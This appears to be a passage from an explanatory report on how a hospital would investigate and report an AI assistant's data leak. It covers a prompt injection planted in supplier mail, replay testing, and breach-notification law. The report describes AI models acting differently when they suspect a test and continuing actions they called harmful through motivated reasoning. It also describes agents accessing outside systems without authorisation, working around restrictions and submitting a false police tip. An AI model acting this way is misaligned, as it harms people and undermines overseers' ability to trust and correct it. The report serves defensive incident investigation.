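A replay can also go wrong if the model treats it as a test. Järviniemi and colleagues think Opus 5.5 may have behaved better partly because it more often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis because it so often treated the setting as simulated in its reasoning. They also corrected some misleading words in the original summary, so even the runs without clarifications were not exact repeats. The hospital's imitation mail tool should therefore return the same kind of confirmation as the real one, and the investigator should check the model's reasoning, if available, for remarks about testing.

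### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

Asking the assistant why it sent the email would be much quicker but unreliable, because the model has no stored record of the computation that produced the earlier tool call and can only predict an answer from its current context. If the hospital asks in a new session, that context may not include the supplier's message, and the answer would be a guess based on whatever the investigator provides.

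Järviniemi and colleagues compared what models said with what they did. Once the summary contained about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that continuing would be harmful and outside the test's scope, but it still continued in every run, even with 16 clarifications. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently did something they had said would harm a real person. The gap between words and actions depended on the question, and was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the person was real.

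The models often gave bad reasons. The researchers listed 15 invalid arguments for thinking that the person was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested. The most common was that the person's software project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers found no invalid arguments for thinking that the person was real. The longer Mythos 5 continued, the more often it described the person as simulated, but the new evidence did not support this. A model reviewed 25 of these runs and rated the tool results as evidence against the person being part of the test in 18 runs, and as evidence for it in one.

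Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task. They say their evidence for the cause is indirect because they had no details of the training.

Reasoning written during the task is better evidence than an answer given afterwards, but it can still leave out what matters. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs that continued contained any explicit reasoning about harm. Some services show only a summary of the reasoning, written by another model. In the replays, 15% to 45% of the transcripts with summarised reasoning contained what looked like refusals to continue, and the researchers think these came from the summarising model. An investigator could easily mistake them for the agent's own refusals.

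The reasoning was still essential to AISI's investigation, and the hospital should read the model's reasoning if it has it. A remark about the supplier's request would show the investigator which passage to test first, but the absence of one would not rule out the message as the cause.

A model's full confession needs the same checks as a denial. *I leaked secrets* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that admitted to leaking live passwords and personnel-system tokens after reading whole configuration files in ten sessions. Such an admission helps investigators decide where to look. They can use file-access logs to check whether the assistant read those files and in how many sessions, and use the systems concerned to check whether the passwords still worked. The owner should change the passwords at once, since doing so does little harm if the confession is wrong. Investigators would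 need a replay to support the assistant's explanation of why it read the files, and its list of leaked items might be incomplete.

### Establishing what left and removing what remains

The investigator can get the text of the email from the mail server rather than relying on the assistant's description of it. The server also shows whether there were other recipients. Even if no second email was sent, data may also have left through image requests, links, shared documents or other companies' tools, so the investigator needs to check those too.

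Somebody who knows the ward should then read the summary. Most readers might be unable to identify the patient from "A woman complained that nobody saw her until late evening", but a supplier's engineer who visited that evening could know exactly who she was. The hospital may have to notify people before this work is finished.

Deleting the supplier's message isn't enough to remove the cause, because the search index may hold its own copy and the assistant may have saved part of the message as a note. In one of the incidents that Cai, Kim and Liu studied, the attacker sent a chat message to Quivr, an open-source assistant, which stored it in memory and later retrieved it during another user's conversation. The analyst traced the two sessions separately and found that both used the same table of chat history. Hiding the attacker's conversation would not have helped if the table still contained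 the text.

The hospital should keep its preserved copies, remove the message and anything derived from it from the live systems, and rebuild the index. It can then repeat the clerk's request on a test copy of the cleaned system. If the planted passage still appears in the assistant's context, the cleanup missed a copy.

### Checking other sessions

The supplier may have sent the same text to other staff, and other sessions may have retrieved it without leaking anything yet. The hospital can search its records for the message's ID and the hash of the passage, then for similar wording, since an attacker may have varied the text. It should search all of the assistant's sessions, not just the purchasing department's.

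An early search for incidents can be too narrow. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which the company believed its models might have had internet access. The company found three incidents of unauthorised access to outside systems. In August, while gathering records for an outside evaluator, it found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, from tests where models also had internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January.

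The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. It found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This search looked for traces of access instead of relying on what staff believed about each test. The hospital could likewise search the context for outside text, regardless of what the assistant's settings should have allowed there.

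The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, even though the company had the full transcripts. Less serious events can also go unnoticed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, worked around access restrictions or used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

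In one case, a model was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. No confidential data leaked, but the detection problem is the same as the hospital's, because submitting a form is an ordinary action for an agent that uses websites. The hospital learned of its own leak within a day only because the supplier rang, which an attacker would not have done.

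### Four possible findings

The investigation should end by distinguishing between the possible causes, because they need different repairs. The third column gives the replay's probable result if the investigator replaced the suspicious outside text.

| Finding | Main evidence | Replay without the outside text | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside text misled the assistant | A passage from outside prompts the action | The leak becomes rare | Remove the text; restrict what the assistant can do after reading such text |
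| Somebody configured the system badly | Access, labels or tools differ from what the hospital intended | The leak may continue | Correct the setting and test it |
| The assistant over-shared unprompted | Neither the user nor outside text asked for the data | The leak continues | Narrow the data or the tools; test for over-sharing |
| The user misused the assistant | The user's own request seeks the data for an improper purpose | The leak continues | Restrict the user's access; check who was using the account |

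More than one finding can apply. The invented replay results support the first, because replacing the passage reduced the leaks from 18 to one. The remaining leak suggests that the assistant occasionally over-shares without prompting, although one leak in 50 runs isn't enough to estimate how often. The hospital also has to find out why a purchasing assistant could search complaints. This was a configuration error if nobody meant to allow it, but if a manager approved it, the setting worked as intended and the hospital should reconsider the decision.

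In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. AISI had enabled internet access deliberately. Fixing the connection would address part of the cause of Anthropic's incidents, but the connection does not explain why Mythos 5 carried on in AISI's replays after the summary described the person as real.

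User misuse is the easiest conclusion for investigators to reach by mistake, because an ordinary access log would show the clerk's name in all four cases. The recorded request, "Answer this morning's supplier mail", is the best evidence that the clerk never asked for the complaint.

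## What must be reported when nobody can show exactly what left?

The hospital may have to report the leak before it finishes investigating. Breach rules in both the US and the EU allow for incomplete knowledge, but the organisation must justify any decision not to notify. A hospital with poor logs may therefore have to notify more people than one with good logs.

### Rules written with copied records in mind

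Breach notices mostly describe the affected records. Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, an organisation must, where possible, give the approximate number of people and records concerned. A US health breach notice lists the types of information involved, such as names, social security numbers and diagnoses. An organisation can easily provide these details after somebody copies a database.

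These questions are harder to answer for the hospital's email, which contains no record and nothing on that list. A log might show that the assistant read the whole complaint file, but the email conveyed only a sentence's worth of information from it. Reporting everything the assistant read would overstate the leak, and reporting only the identifiers in the email would suggest that nothing leaked.

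The US law HIPAA and the GDPR can both apply to a leak even if it involved no exact copy and no attacker. HIPAA covers any impermissible access, use or disclosure, and the GDPR covers accidental disclosure as well as theft. Both apply only if the information concerns an identifiable person, which is hard to determine with a semantic leak.

Under HIPAA, a hospital can treat health information as anonymous if it removes 18 listed types of identifier and has no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. The assistant's summary may meet the first condition, but it fails the second once the hospital learns that the supplier's engineer was on the ward on the evening the summary describes and could recognise the patient.

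Under the GDPR, data is personal if anyone could identify the person it describes by means they are reasonably likely to use. The European Commission proposed narrowing this definition, but EU member states decided in October 2026 to keep it, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

### HIPAA presumes a breach

The US rule is in eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2009), part of the online code of federal regulations. An impermissible disclosure counts as a breach unless the hospital demonstrates a low probability that the information has been compromised. Its risk assessment must cover at least four factors:

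- the nature and extent of the information, including how easily someone could re-identify the patient
- who received it
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
- how far the hospital has reduced the risk

The rule has a few exceptions. One covers staff who open information by mistake, in good faith and within their authority, and don't use or share it further. The Copilot Chat fault, which showed users summaries of their own confidential mail, would at most have fallen under this exception.

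After a breach, the hospital must notify everyone whose information it knows or reasonably believes was involved, without unreasonable delay and within 60 calendar days of discovery. A breach counts as discovered on the first day the hospital knew of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence, so an alert that nobody read could start the 60-day period.

If the breach affects 500 people or more, the hospital must notify the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) when it notifies the patients. It reports smaller breaches to HHS once a year. If a breach affects more than 500 residents of one state, the hospital must also notify prominent media outlets there.

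An AI provider that handles patient data for a hospital is normally a "business associate". It must tell the hospital about a breach within 60 days of discovering it, and identify the affected patients as far as possible. In attacks like ShadowLeak, the key evidence is on the provider's servers. Sixty days is a long time to wait for it, so the hospital should ask for a shorter deadline in its contract.

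### The GDPR's 72 hours

Article 33 of the GDPR requires an organisation to notify the supervisory authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to result in a risk to people's rights and freedoms. Article 34 requires it to tell the people affected only if the risk to them is likely to be high. The organisation can send the authority details in phases, so it can meet the deadline without knowing everything.

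In its guidelines, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, considers an organisation "aware" of a breach once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that an incident has compromised personal data. The organisation may first investigate briefly, but if it delays and a breach did occur, regulators may treat the delay as a failure to notify.

In an EDPB example close to the hospital case, an outsider tells an organisation that they have accidentally received a customer's data, and provides evidence. The organisation is then aware of the breach without further investigation. The supplier's call is slightly weaker evidence, because the email names nobody and the hospital has to check whether it describes a real patient.

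In another EDPB example, an organisation loses a USB stick with unencrypted data and has to notify even though it may never find out whether anyone read the data. The EDPB's reason is that the organisation has certainly lost the stick. The hospital still has its complaint file, so for missing logs the example supports notification only by analogy.

These guidelines do not cover assistants that reword records. In August 2024, the Dutch regulator warned about chatbots after organisations reported that staff had entered personal data into them, including patients' medical data. The warning was about staff pasting data into chatbots, not about agents. In June 2026, the EDPB adopted a common template for breach notices, with predefined options, and put it out for consultation until 5 August. The template should make notices easier to file, but it won't provide facts that are missing from the logs.

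### What a bank would report

Banks in the EU have a separate duty under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. They have to report only "major" incidents, but much faster. They must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. They must then send an intermediate report within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one.

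An incident's classification depends on factors such as whether it affects critical services, how many clients it affects and whether data has been lost. If a bank cannot determine the number of clients affected, the rules let it estimate. A leak of one sentence about one client would rarely qualify as a major incident. The decision is harder when the bank cannot tell whether its assistant disclosed information about one client or ten thousand, and the bank has very little time to decide.

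An incident can count as major with fewer other effects if it involves malicious, unauthorised access to a bank's systems. Whether a planted instruction counts as such access is open to interpretation, because the assistant that followed it used permissions it really had.

The same leak can also require a GDPR notice. A lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026) says many businesses face parallel reporting duties for a single incident, and expects the EU's proposed single entry point for reports to have limited impact.

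### Who has to prove it?

Under HIPAA, the hospital has the burden of showing either that it sent every required notice or that the disclosure was not a breach. HHS states this in commentary reprinted in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*. Without the text of an email, the hospital will struggle to show that the email was harmless.

The presumption applies only if there was an impermissible disclosure, access or use, and the rule does not presume that one happened. A hospital with no logs might therefore never learn of anything to report. The reasonable-diligence test reduces the advantage of having no logs but does not remove it.

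Deciding what to report is harder when the log shows what the assistant read but not what it sent. Suppose a planted instruction made the assistant open 40 complaints, and the hospital can find only one email that it sent. HHS said in 2016 that a ransomware attack that encrypts patient data is normally presumed to be a breach, even without proof of copying, because the attacker has taken control of the data. If HHS reasoned the same way about injected instructions, all 40 complaints would be presumed breached. That is an inference from guidance on a different kind of attack, and the hospital could argue that the attacker controlled the assistant's actions but never held the complaints.

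The GDPR has a similar effect through its accountability principle, which requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate compliance. Recital 85, an explanatory passage in the regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016), applies this principle to breaches by letting an organisation skip the notice if it can demonstrate that a risk is unlikely. In a 2023 compensation case, the EU's Court of Justice also ruled that the organisation has to prove its security was adequate.

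An organisation must record even a breach that requires no notice, and the authority can inspect those records. Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* adds that failing to notify and having inadequate security are separate infringements. The fine for failing to notify can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover.

### The hospital reports twice

Suppose the supplier rings at 10:00 on 4 March. In the first version of this scenario, the hospital has the full retrieval trace and the text of the email. The trace shows one disclosure, from complaint file 931, and a search of other sessions finds no others.

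In the second version, the hospital has only a mail log with senders, recipients, times and sizes. It shows three emails from the assistant to the supplier on 3 March. The mail system kept no copies, and the supplier has deleted all three. The supplier remembers only that one described a woman who had waited until late evening. The complaints store covers 640 patients, and nine complaints fit that description. (These numbers are invented.)

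| | Full retrieval trace | Mail log only |
|---|---|---|
| Patients possibly affected | One | Nine for the remembered email; up to 640 for the other two |
| What the supplier learned | One sentence, without a name | Unknown |
| HIPAA, notice to patients | One by 3 May, or none if the hospital shows a low probability of compromise | Probably nine by 3 May |
| HIPAA, notice to HHS | In the annual report, if it is a breach | In the annual report for nine; with the patients' notices for 640 |
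| GDPR, notice to the authority | By 10:00 on 7 March, unless risk is unlikely | By 10:00 on 7 March, with estimates and later updates |
| GDPR, notice to patients | Only if high risk is likely | Same test, but harder to rule out high risk |

With the full trace, much depends on whether the engineer was on the ward that evening. If he was, he may know who complained, and the hospital should notify her. If nobody from the supplier was there and the supplier confirms it has deleted the trace, a US hospital could reasonably document a low probability of compromise and notify nobody.

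An EU hospital could use the same facts to argue that risk is unlikely. In one of the EDPB's 18 invented examples, an insurance agent receives a file on about two dozen customers by mistake, reports it at once and deletes it. The insurer only has to record the breach internally. But that agent was bound by professional secrecy, and the supplier may not be. A hospital complaint is also likely to reveal something about the patient's health.

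With only the mail log, the hospital does not know what the email said, so it cannot assess the first HIPAA factor and the presumption of a breach stands. The rule gives no percentage for a "reasonable" belief, and each of the nine women has about a one-in-nine (11%) chance of being the one affected. Notifying all nine is the more defensible reading, even though eight of them will worry about a leak that did not involve them. If the hospital treated 11% as too low, it would notify nobody, although it is almost certain that one of the nine was affected.

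The other two emails are harder to judge. They may have been about delivery dates, and the rule does not require the hospital to presume that they disclosed anything. But if investigators find signs that someone had taken over the supplier's mail account and was steering the assistant, the hospital has less reason to assume the emails were harmless. Counting all 640 patients because of three short emails would take the hospital past the 500-person threshold and probably lead to media notices.

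DataGuidance describes another EDPB example, in which a hospital hit by ransomware has logs of all outgoing data, including email. Such logs can show that nothing left, but if something did leave, a log without the text cannot show what it meant. A full trace can also add to what must be reported, since it might reveal that the other two emails contained complaints as well.

### Duties to keep logs

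HIPAA's security rule requires audit controls that "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic patient data. This applies to the hospital's assistant if it can search patients' files. The rule does not list the fields to record, so it does not expressly require a retrieval trace. HIPAA also requires organisations to keep certain documentation, including their breach assessments, for six years. Whether that covers raw logs is disputed, but the hospital should at least keep the entries an assessment relies on.

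The GDPR has no general article on audit logs. The EDPB's guidelines mention log analysers as one way to detect breaches, and note that logs may be personal data about staff.

The EU's AI Act is more explicit, but only for high-risk systems. These must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

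These duties do not apply yet. An amendment, the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Daten-Omnibus* that the new deadlines have been in force since July. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives these deadlines as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first is for systems with listed uses, such as emergency patient triage, and the second is for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

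An assistant that answers supplier mail is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, so the Act may never require the hospital to log what the assistant does. Even for a triage system, the Act requires logs of events that help to identify risks and monitor operation, not of every passage in the model's context. The hospital could therefore keep a compliant log and still be unable to say what an email disclosed.

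### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The rest of the Digital Omnibus would relax the GDPR's breach rules. The Commission proposed extending the reporting deadline from 72 to 96 hours and focusing notices on higher-risk incidents, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The member states' position, announced on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), also proposes 96 hours. The legal deadline is still 72 hours, as Diario Sabemos stresses in *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). Cornelißen expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which negotiations can begin.

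The Council of the EU's June draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would require organizations to notify the authority only when a breach is likely to pose a high risk to people. It would still require them to assess and document each breach and demonstrate compliance. The hospital with a full trace could probably record the leak internally without notifying the authority. The hospital with only a mail log would have an extra day under the 96-hour proposal, but would still have to explain how it assessed the risk of an email it could not read.
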